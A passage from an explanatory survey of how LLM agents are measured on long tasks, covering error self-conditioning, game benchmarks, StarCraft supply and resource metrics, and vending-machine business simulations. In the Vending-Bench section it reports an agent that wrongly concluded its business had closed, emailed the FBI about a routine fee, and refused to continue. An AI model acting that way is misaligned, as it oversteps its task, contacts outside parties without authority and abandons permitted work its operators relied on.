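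*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, an accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps and 99.9% gives about 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can make the feasible task ten times longer.

In the experiment, however, accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations. The growing transcript might make each step harder, or a model might be more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To tell these apart, they rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

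Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones stayed nearly perfect. But every model, including the very large ones, became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

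Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when their entire history was wrong. They may have avoided it because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the transcript and they worked out each turn afresh. Asking models to check their previous total was less reliable. It helped some at first, but the checking filled up the transcript and introduced new errors.

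Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Without reasoning, even large models managed no more than about six. These are 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to the current limit.

The researchers use these results to reinterpret the Tower of Hanoi failures reported by Shojaee and colleagues. They argue that models that followed the correct method for many moves before making a mistake had a plan but failed to execute it. This explanation fits the late first errors in the Tower of Hanoi but not the early ones in the river crossing.

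It is less clear how common self-conditioning is in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. But they looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent can also do that because it never understood the problem.

#### A wrong number that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up this work with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model received a record and had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and indicate whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately, mainly for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

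Without intervention, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200, partly because codes from much earlier were repeated only late in the task. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the harness stated the correct count before each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

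This failure differs from the one Sinha and colleagues measured. After the change, the model still added one correctly at every step, and their accuracy measure would count those steps as correct because it ignores errors carried over from earlier turns. In a game, an agent that overestimates its coins by 10 could do every later calculation correctly and still be unable to afford a unit.

Repeating the true state therefore seems worthwhile, but extra text can also cause errors. Irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs. A list of the codes it had already seen had the same effect, even though the list reduced its errors in recognising repeats. These were small models without reasoning, the kind most prone to copying their own history.

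### Infeasible plans and poor ones

The puzzles above need only a few moves, and the bookkeeping task needs no plan. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tests long plans in a role-playing game where a character gathers materials, crafts equipment and fights monsters. The model reads a description of the game and writes the whole plan as Python code, with no chance to correct it later. The tasks need about 40 actions on average at the easiest level and about 940 at the hardest.

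Every crafting action has preconditions. The character must be at the right workshop, have enough skill and carry the ingredients, some of which have to be crafted first. The model must also choose equipment that will win the fight, which takes some arithmetic. If an attack has strength *a*, the equipment boosts it by *b* percent and the monster resists *r* percent, the damage per turn is

*d* = *a*(1 + *b*/100) − *a*(*r*/100)

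With an attack of 20 and a 10% boost, against 30% resistance, a character does 22 − 6 = 16 damage each turn and kills a monster with 100 health on the seventh turn. If the character's own health runs out first, the plan fails.

A plan can therefore be infeasible, for example because it gathers five bars of metal for a sword that needs six. It can also be executable but poor, if the character crafts everything correctly and then loses the fight with the wrong equipment. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred, as a share of 180 tasks. (The categories don't quite add up to the total for every model.)

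| Model | All failures | Wrong equipment only | Wrong equipment and execution errors | Execution errors only | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 8.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 16.1% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 39.4% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 26.1% | 32.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 12.2% | 34.4% | 3.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 100% | 8.9% | 67.8% | 10.6% | 12.8% |

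The weakest model usually chose the wrong equipment and made execution errors in the same plan. For GPT-5 and o3, more than half of the failures came from choosing the wrong equipment in a plan that was otherwise sound, which a validity check would not have caught. A validity check would also miss some execution errors, because Anokhin and colleagues count redundant steps among them, and a redundant step doesn't make a plan infeasible.

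The tests also award partial credit for useful actions, so an agent can score well by doing most of the crafting even if it loses the final fight. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning both scored about 74 out of 100 on this measure, but GPT-4.1 completed 31.7% of the tasks and Claude completed 44.4%.

The hardest tasks required the character to build up its skills first and added tempting items that it could never craft because the world lacked an ingredient. With both changes, Grok 4's success rate fell from 80% to 65%, and GPT-5's fell from 55% to 20%. This level had only about 20 tasks, so differences of one or two tasks mean little.

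The model can also write code that repeats an action in a loop, so a plan of 940 actions takes far fewer than 940 separate decisions. The hardest tasks contain about 41 distinct milestones. HeroBench is therefore a better test of working out quantities and dependencies than of staying accurate over hundreds of decisions.

Its results also show that pass@k can be far higher than the success rate per attempt. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 0.6% of attempts at the second-easiest level, but it solved 30% of the tasks at least once when given 200 attempts at each. With reasoning, it succeeded in 20% of attempts and solved 75% of the tasks within 10 attempts.

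### Valid moves that achieve nothing

An agent that acts one step at a time can also fail by using up its turns without getting anywhere. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 118 simple arcade-style games, presented as maps made of text characters. The paper's meaningful-step ratio is the share of steps that change either the score or the map. Walking into a wall, doing nothing, and stepping back and forth within four steps don't count.

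GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games. About half of its steps were meaningful (49.7%), but it won only 10.3% of the time. The results for individual games show how loosely the two are connected:

| Game | Meaningful steps | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 96.3% | 80% |
| X-Racer | 94.5% | 0% |
| Freeway | 90.6% | 0% |
| Flower | 71.6% | 100% |
| Deceptizelda | 32.6% | 100% |
| Surround | 22.1% | 100% |

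Across 2,250 episodes by nine models in six of the games, the correlation between the ratio and winning was only 0.21. A weak correlation is to be expected, because moving the character changes the map even when the move is not useful. An agent that walked in circles around a large room would score close to 100%, so a high ratio is not evidence of a plan. A low ratio does suggest that an agent may be stuck.

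The longest run of ineffective steps distinguished wins from losses more clearly than the share of ineffective steps did. The longest run averaged 14 steps in wins and 137 in losses, though part of this gap is probably because lost episodes tended to last longer, which left room for longer runs. The share, which doesn't depend on episode length in the same way, was 46% in wins and 62% in losses.

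Immediate reversals made up 18% of steps in wins and 15% in losses. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of exploration. That may be true in some games, but the highest rates came mostly from a set of hard Sokoban puzzles that the models rarely solved. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its previous move in about three-quarters of its steps on one level.

The harness may cause some of the repetition. By default, the agent sees only the current map, with no record of what it has tried. If it walks into a wall, the map stays the same, so the agent gets the same prompt and may well give the same answer. Adding a history of up to 20,000 tokens made no statistically significant difference to win rates, but with five runs per level, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

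The form of the history seems to matter too. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a loop when an agent repeats an action it has already tried and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks for training agents, replacing the full history with a summary raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%. Training the model on examples of its own loops cut the rate to 6.1% and the number of steps per task by about two-thirds. Qwen3-8B didn't complete noticeably more tasks as a result, so loops evidently weren't the main reason it failed. However, completion rates for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions rose by about seven percentage points.

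## Supply and resource measures in strategy games

A long plan can also fail because of an action the agent never took. In StarCraft II, a player who forgets to build supply capacity for a growing army has to stop training soldiers minutes later, even though every command was valid. Several research groups therefore log how agents use resources and supply capacity during a game, as well as who wins.

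### Money, supply and a missing Pylon

Workers collect two resources, minerals and gas, which are useful only once the player spends them on more workers, buildings and soldiers. A worker costs 50 minerals and eventually brings in far more. A player who trains many workers early will have a larger income later, but fewer soldiers if an attack comes soon.

Every unit also takes up supply. For the Protoss, one of the game's three races, a worker takes up 1 supply and a basic soldier 2. The main building provides 15, and each Pylon, a building that costs 100 minerals, adds 8, up to a total of 200. When the supply is full, the player can't train more units, however many resources they have. A Pylon takes roughly 20 seconds to build, so the player has to order it before the supply runs out.

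*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from a Protoss game after 4 minutes and 18 seconds. The player has 175 minerals and is using 36 of 39 supply. Two buildings have six soldiers queued between them. Two of the soldiers are already in training, and the other four need 8 supply. Only 3 supply is free, so one more soldier can start training before a lack of supply stops both buildings.

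DeepSeek-V3's prompt included a warning that supply was low and an instruction to build a Pylon immediately. The model noted that it had 3 supply left and that the rule applied below 7, but concluded that a Pylon was "not urgent yet". It then ordered two more soldiers for a total of 225 minerals, although the player couldn't afford both. The engine can reject the unaffordable soldier, which would slightly lower the valid-action rate, but that rate doesn't reflect the missing Pylon because the model never ordered one. In the full system, a second call to the model checks each plan against the rules and might catch both mistakes.

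### Blocked time and supply usage

The supply block ratio is the share of the game during which the player can't produce units because the supply cap has been reached:

supply block ratio = time at the cap ÷ length of the game

A player blocked for 60 seconds of a 600-second game has a ratio of 10%. Lower is better, but a player who never builds anything scores 0% because they never reach the cap.

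Supply usage is the share of the current supply cap that a player's units take up. Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, average this share over all steps. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, divide the total supply used across all steps by the sum of the caps. If a player uses 15 of 15 supply at one step and 90 of 180 at another, the first method gives 75% and the second gives 105 ÷ 195, or 54%. The second method gives more weight to the late game, when the caps are larger.

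High usage is supposed to be good, but it is hard to interpret without the block ratio. A Protoss player starts with 12 workers and room for 15, which gives these results for four invented players in a 600-second game:

| Player | Block ratio | Average supply usage |
|---|---|---|
| Trains soldiers steadily but builds Pylons a little late | 10% | 90% |
| Does nothing at all | 0% | 80% |
| Builds twice as much capacity as it needs | 0% | 50% |
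| Fills the first 15 places within a minute and never adds more | 90% | 99% |

The two measures conflict because a blocked player is by definition using all of its supply. The idle player scores fairly well on both.

The block ratio also depends on how it is calculated. Ma and colleagues count only the time before the player first reaches 200 supply, the most the game allows. Shen and colleagues' formula uses the whole game, so an agent with a full army of 200 would count as blocked. A player using 38 of 39 supply is below the cap but still can't train a soldier that needs 2.

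### Different measures with the same name

"Resource utilisation" has no settled meaning in these studies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, avoid the name and report a resource conversion rate, the share of collected resources that the player spends. The other StarCraft studies measure something else:

| Study | Name of the measure | Calculation | Better when |
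|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Resource utilization ratio | Minerals and gas used ÷ game duration | Lower |
| Tang and colleagues | Resource collection (RPM) | All minerals and gas collected | Higher |
| Shen and colleagues | Resource utilization ratio | Minerals and gas spent ÷ number of timesteps | Higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Resource conversion rate | Resources spent ÷ resources collected | Higher |

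The two studies use the same name and nearly the same formula but disagree about whether a high value is good. Ma and colleagues write that a high value indicates underused resources, which doesn't follow from their formula. Their figures don't fit the formula either. They report 7,875 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30,356 for a fine-tuned ChatGLM3, but a player in an example from Zhang and colleagues collected only about 1,600 minerals and gas per minute, far too little for anyone to spend 30,000 a minute. The figures may instead reflect unspent resources, which would explain why Ma and colleagues consider high values bad.

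Clearly defined measures can still rank players in opposite orders. Suppose that in 600 seconds one player collects 6,000 resources and spends 4,800, while another collects 1,000 and spends 950. The first has a conversion rate of 80% and spends 8 resources per second. The second has a conversion rate of 95% but spends only 1.6 per second, and will probably lose to an army several times larger. None of the four measures shows whether the player bought anything useful.

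### The early StarCraft results

Ma and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *AgentBoard*) built TextStarCraft II, the environment that later studies extended or used for comparison. It describes the game in text and lets the model choose what to build, train and research, while scripts place the buildings and control the soldiers in battle. Nine models, all now long out of date, each played 20 games as Protoss against the built-in computer player at level 5. (Level 7 is the hardest that doesn't cheat.) These are five of them:

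| Model | Games won | Block ratio | Average supply usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 3.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 7.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 | 4.2% | 72.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 2.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 | 4.7% | 57.5% |

Claude 2.1 had the lowest block ratio of the nine models and won 3 games, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest and won 11. Supply usage was a much better guide to wins, with a correlation of about 0.88 across the nine models. But it only works for agents that are building an army, since the idle player in the earlier example, at 80%, would have scored higher than all nine models.

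Supply usage also helped identify which winning games made better training data. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on different sets of recorded games, the model trained on the quarter of winning games with the highest usage won 54 of 100 games, compared with 29 for the model trained on the quarter with the lowest. It's less clear that filtering by usage was better than keeping every win, because a model trained on all the winning games won 48, too close to 54 to show a difference.

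*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) uses the same interface for EpicStar, an agent that retrieves actions from a scripted player's recorded wins. With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 15 of 20 games at level 5, against 12 of 20 for the original agent. The maps were different, and a gap of three wins could easily be luck. EpicStar's block ratio was 13.9%, compared with 3.4% for the original agent. Wu and Hu explain that EpicStar does not accept surrenders, so games it has already won continue until it fills its supply.

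Extended victories can't be the whole explanation for the blocking. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, EpicStar won 57.5% of its games at level 5 and only 15% at level 6, yet its block ratio barely changed, from 11.2% to 10.4%. If extended victories caused most of the blocking, the ratio should have dropped much further. Perhaps the agent trains units faster and leaves less spare capacity, since its supply usage was also higher than the original agent's.

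*DSGBench* includes supply usage and resource collection in a wider benchmark of six games, among them StarCraft II, Civilization and Diplomacy. Tang and colleagues combine these two measures with measures from three other games into a single score for strategic planning. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.9 and GPT-4o scored 54.6. A combined score may be convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether Gemini managed its supply better or negotiated better in Diplomacy.

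### More valid actions, fewer wins

SC2Arena, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, covers all three races and has the model control individual units. Their agent, StarEvolve, uses one model call to choose a strategy and another to turn it into commands, and checks both for mistakes. The table gives its results against the level 6 computer player. Each row covers about 60 games, split equally among the races.

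| Model | Games won | Valid actions | Block ratio | Spent per timestep | Average length of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 ± 10.0% | 47.8 ± 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.6 | 812 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.0 ± 8.5% | 73.0 ± 3.6% | 4.2% | 8.5 | 477 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 71.7 ± 10.0% | 85.5 ± 3.7% | 4.6% | 8.6 | 410 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 ± 6.2% | 88.5 ± 3.4% | 2.8% | 11.1 | 382 s |

Qwen2.5-7B won 33 games and Qwen3-8B won 27, although fewer than half of Qwen2.5-7B's actions were valid. Two equally strong agents would often differ by that many wins, so the results don't establish that Qwen2.5-7B played better. Qwen3-8B's share of valid actions was clearly higher, by 25 percentage points, but this did not bring a visible advantage in wins. Qwen3-8B also spent money faster and took much less time to win the games it won, so it would have ranked higher on the economic figures too.

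Another of their experiments separates validity from winning more convincingly. Shen and colleagues removed parts of StarEvolve and tested Qwen2.5-7B against the level 7 player:

| Version | Games won | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Without the strategy call | 40.0% | 50.6% |
| Without the checks | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| Without either | 1.7% | 20.8% |

The two versions without checks had almost the same share of valid actions, but the one that still chose a strategy first won about 22 of 60 games and the other won 1, a difference too large to be luck. At this level of validity, an agent's results evidently depend on which valid actions it takes.

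Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on actions from winning games, selecting those followed by growth in the army and economy over the next 30 seconds. The model's valid-action rate at level 6 rose from 48% to 86%, and its wins rose from 33 to 43 of 60 games, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Its block ratio hardly changed, but it had little room to improve because the agent's instructions already included a reminder to build capacity whenever supply ran low.

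### Looking five seconds ahead

A player could avoid some supply blocks by predicting them. Zhang and colleagues trained StarWM, a version of Qwen3-8B, to do this. Given the current state and a proposed action, it predicts, in text, what the player will see five seconds later. They trained it on about 50,000 examples from 80 games played by a scripted bot.

The agent first proposes an action, then reads StarWM's prediction and decides whether to revise the action. In one case it proposed a Supply Depot, the human race's counterpart to a Pylon. StarWM predicted that the agent would have only 50 minerals left and still have 18 unused supply, so the agent trained a worker instead. Revisions can also add a Supply Depot, and with the larger model, the agent added this action most often.

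Zhang and colleagues tested the method with two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, playing 20 games in each setting. The figures show the change from the model alone to the model with StarWM:

| Model and opponent | Games won | Block ratio | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, level 5 | 0% → 10% | 64% → 5% | 18% → 86% |
| 8B, level 6 | 5% → 10% | 58% → 11% | 28% → 82% |
| 8B, level 7 | 0% → 20% | 59% → 6% | 25% → 82% |
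| 32B, level 5 | 20% → 50% | 25% → 6% | 41% → 86% |
| 32B, level 6 | 25% → 40% | 21% → 6% | 55% → 84% |
| 32B, level 7 | 20% → 50% | 16% → 5% | 62% → 82% |

With only 20 games per setting, no single increase in wins is conclusive. Across the three levels, the 32B agent's wins rose from 13 to 28 out of 60 games, which is unlikely to be luck, and the 8B agent's rose from 1 to 8.

It would be easy to conclude that the agents won more because they were blocked less, or because more of their actions were valid. A comparison of partial versions at level 7 makes that doubtful:

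| Version of the 8B agent | Wins in 20 games | Block ratio | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 58.7% | 25.3% |
| Reviews its own action | 1 | 9.2% | 78.0% |
| Review with a prediction from untrained Qwen3-8B | 2 | 10.0% | 78.4% |
| Review with a prediction from StarWM | 4 | 5.5% | 82.1% |

Asking the model to review its action produced about 93% of the total improvement in both the block ratio and validity, but only one win. The differences in wins are too small to prove that StarWM's predictions helped beyond this review. But the experiment shows that an agent can fix most of its supply problems and invalid actions and still lose nearly every game.

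The two model sizes give stronger evidence, since neither the block ratio nor the share of valid actions explains the difference in their wins. With StarWM, the 8B and 32B agents were similar on both measures, but the 32B agent won 28 of 60 games and the 8B agent won 8. Even without StarWM, the 32B agent won 13, although it was blocked more often and made more invalid actions than the 8B agent with StarWM.

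The measure that followed the wins most closely was the value of enemy soldiers destroyed divided by the value of the agent's own losses. With StarWM at level 7, this was 51% for the 32B agent and 20% for the 8B agent. But winning battles is a large part of winning the game, so this measure comes close to restating the result and doesn't explain why the larger model fought better. StarWM probably did little to improve the fighting, because it predicted enemy units' positions slightly less accurately than simply assuming that they stayed put.

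A very high block ratio seems to be enough to lose a game. The 8B model alone spent about 60% of its time unable to train units and won one of 60 games. Below about 10%, differences in the ratio do little to predict who will win.

The ratio depends on the harness as well as the model. Qwen3-8B was blocked 4% of the time at level 6 in the study by Shen and colleagues, and 58% of the time when running on its own in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The second study used only one race and one map, but the gap is probably due more to StarEvolve, the harness in the first study, which checks each plan and reminds the model when supply is low.

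### What logs of money, scouting and combat add

Economic measures leave out what the player knows about the enemy and what happens when the armies meet. *From Winning to Understanding*, a benchmark based on the strategy game Red Alert and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 30-minute matches and logs economic growth and spending, the ratio of combat losses, and how much of the map the player can see. None of the six AI systems tested was best at everything. A system could manage its economy well and still coordinate its attacks badly.

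Combining these measures can help find the cause of a loss. Suppose two agents lose their bases in the twentieth minute. If one had a small income throughout, it probably needed more workers. If the other had a large income and army but had seen little of the map, it may have built the wrong soldiers or failed to see the attack coming. A player whose army has just died also sees less of the map and earns less, so logs from before the decisive battle are more useful than averages over the whole match.

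*TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can follow the rules and still waste its money. In its tower-defence game, enemies walk along fixed roads towards the player's base, and the player buys towers to stop them. Some of the permitted building sites are too far from any road for a tower to hit an enemy. The models consistently built on these sites, even though the prompt contained the coordinates needed to rule them out. Building such a tower counts as a valid action and as money spent, but contributes nothing to the defence.

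The models also didn't upgrade towers when they had enough gold, and used area attacks when no enemies were present. Wang and colleagues found these mistakes by reading through games. Dividing each tower's damage by its price would be a simple way to detect useless towers automatically.

Adding a picture of the screen to the text description changed scores and validity in opposite directions. The table gives averages over five levels as a share of the human experts' results, with five runs per level:

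| Model | Score, text only → with picture | Valid actions, text only → with picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% → 42% | 86% → 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% → 41% | 85% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% → 30% | 87% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 21% → 26% | 70% → 63% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 21% → 7% | 32% → 35% |

The picture may have helped the better models choose useful places for towers but made their coordinates less precise, though the study didn't test this. Some of the changes in score are small enough to be due to chance. Without the picture, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B had the same average score, even though Qwen's actions were valid more than twice as often.

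A controlled scenario can test an agent's economy more directly than a log. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) includes a small game where the agent must meet production and income targets within a time limit. The agent still has to decide when to invest in growth and when to produce units, but an agent with a good economy doesn't fail the test because it lost a battle.

### Pausing the game and automating the orders

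Most of these tests pause the game while the model generates its reply. Kim and colleagues do this to measure the quality of decisions instead of reaction speed. That is reasonable, but it changes what a supply block means. In a live game, one slow reply can leave a player blocked for ten seconds, whereas an agent blocked for ten seconds of game time in a paused game has usually missed several chances to order a Pylon.

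Pausing the game also removes any penalty for slow decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B took 2.0 seconds per decision on its own and 11.6 seconds with StarWM. StarWM predicts the state five seconds ahead, so in a live game the predicted moment would have passed before the agent acted. The improvement in supply management might hold in live play with a faster model or a prediction further ahead, but results from paused games can't show whether it would.

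Automatic execution removes other parts of the task. In the Red Alert benchmark, the model gives occasional high-level orders and a program carries them out in the same way for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, because no model loses through clumsy unit control, but the test can't measure that control. Some games also automate parts of the economy. The game that Kim and colleagues use handles some energy conversion automatically, and SC2Arena, which otherwise offers detailed control, sends workers to gather resources without an order from the model. An agent can therefore get credit for income that the software partly managed.

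Ma and colleagues ran some games without pauses. In these, a fine-tuned model with 1.8 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, played ten games against each of four people. It won all ten against a beginner and five against a player in the Gold league, and lost every game against a Grandmaster and a professional. Scripts still controlled its soldiers, so the even score against the Gold player reflects both the model's choice of what to build and how well the scripts fought.

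## Running a simulated business on limited stock and cash

Business simulations resemble strategy games. A program enforces the rules, and a single score builds up over months of simulated time. Running out of stock is much like a supply block in StarCraft, because the agent can't sell anything until goods arrive that it should have ordered days earlier. There is often no opponent. The difficulty comes from delay and uncertainty, because orders take days to arrive, customers buy varying amounts, and fees fall due whether or not the agent acts.

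### The last day to reorder

Suppose a vending machine holds 60 cans of a drink and sells 12 a day, and the warehouse has none left. An order takes three days and arrives early enough in the morning to fill the machine before that day's customers come.

| Day | Cans in the morning | Sold | Cans in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
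| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 0, plus any delivery | Up to 12 | |

The latest safe day to order is day 3, so that the cans arrive on day 6. If *S* is the stock on the morning of day 1, *d* the daily sales and *L* the delivery delay in days, then

latest order day = *S* ÷ *d* + 1 − *L* = 60 ÷ 12 + 1 − 3 = 3

with *S* ÷ *d* rounded down. On day 4 the machine still has 24 cans in it and nothing looks wrong, but it's already too late to prevent an empty shelf on day 6.

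The agent can also watch for a reorder point, the stock level at which it has to order. Here that is *d* × *L* = 36 cans. But sales vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent purchases, an agent that orders at 36 cans will run short nearly half the time, while one that orders at 46 will run short about 4% of the time. The agent also has to estimate *d* from its own sales, which understate demand when the shelf is empty because they leave out customers who wanted the product but couldn't buy it.

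A valid, timely order can still be a bad one. Suppose each can costs 3 yuan, sells for 5 and expires 30 days after it reaches the warehouse. On day 3 the agent orders 600 cans, and the engine accepts the order. If the agent sells 12 cans a day, it sells 360 before they expire, for a gross profit of 720 yuan. The other 240 expire, which loses 720 yuan. The order therefore earns nothing, even before rent and labour, while an order for 360 cans would have kept the profit. If the score values stock at its purchase price, it doesn't show the loss until the unsold cans expire, because the order only exchanges 1,800 yuan of cash for 1,800 yuan of stock.

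### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and one vending machine with a $2 daily operating fee. The agent found wholesalers on the web and ordered by email, and GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. Goods reached a storeroom a few days later. The agent then had to tell a second agent, which stood in for a person on site, to stock the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

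Each model played five times, and one person, who had no previous experience of the task, played once. These are some of the results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. As with the chess puzzles, an average over repeated attempts is a poor predictor of a single attempt's result.

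Most of the failures started when the agent read the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods were in the storeroom. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the second agent tried to fill the machine, found nothing and reported an error. The agent could have fixed this ordinary precondition failure by checking again that evening.

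Several agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In Claude's shortest run, the agent announced that the business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, wrote an email to the FBI reporting this as a financial crime, and then refused to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began describing its commands in prose instead of issuing them, and issued no usable command for about 1,300 messages. A count of invalid actions would have revealed o3-mini's problem but largely missed Claude's, because emailing the FBI is a valid action.

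A full memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it reached that limit. Across the models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did better with a memory of 10,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 60,000. These models are now very old, and later ones rarely have this much trouble staying on task.

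### A full year with unreliable suppliers

Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, has since replaced the benchmark with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. In this version, suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Every run lasts one simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is the bank balance on the last day.

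Unsold stock counted towards net worth in the first version but adds nothing to the score in the second, so a sensible agent runs down its stock as the year ends. An order that would have been excellent in June can lose all the money spent on it if placed in late December.

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or changing suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. That estimate is a calculation, and the only human result from the original benchmark was one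 person's $844.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models that played alone six times each and then met in four Arena games:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
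|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

When they had to share customers, Opus earned 12% less and the other two models about a quarter less, which put Opus slightly ahead of Grok. With four games and a gap of $164, that reversal could easily be luck. An Arena balance also depends on who else is playing, so it can't be compared with a balance from a game against different opponents.

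A year of the solo game costs about $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Andon Labs points out that Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for an eighth of the price. If the fees came out of the business's account, Astra's lead would shrink from about $1,090 to $380.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 20 vending machines supplied from one warehouse, so the agent must choose where scarce stock should go, which it wouldn't have to do with a single machine. The machines are in factories, campuses, housing, offices and commercial sites such as hotels. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and empty shelves, chooses from 1,372 products, and runs the network for 180 days. The score is net assets, calculated as cash plus unexpired stock at cost.

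Orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and cans cannot be sold until someone carries them from there to a machine. Each visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day, however much the visitor does there. At the 2-yuan profit per can in the earlier example, a visit must lead to at least 18 extra sales to cover its cost. The warehouse charges rent on every unit, stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

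An AutoVend agent can let its cash balance fall below zero without paying interest or ending the run, so the engine never rejects an order for lack of cash. AutoVend therefore tests how well an agent manages stock, but it can't show whether the agent would avoid bankruptcy.

Shi and colleagues compared five models from 2026 with a rule-based controller that uses standard methods of stock control. The controller estimates demand from the past 30 days and refills the machines weekly. To decide how much to hold, it uses a textbook formula called the critical ratio:

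critical ratio = cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover)

If a missed sale costs 2 yuan and an unsold item costs 0.5 yuan, the controller should hold enough stock to meet demand 80% of the time, because 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80%. It tries small price changes and keeps those that raise profit.

| Agent | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation | Tool calls | Yuan gained per dollar of model fees |
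|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 3,950 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based controller | 211.0 | – | 1,624 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 670 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 2,118 | 31,010 |
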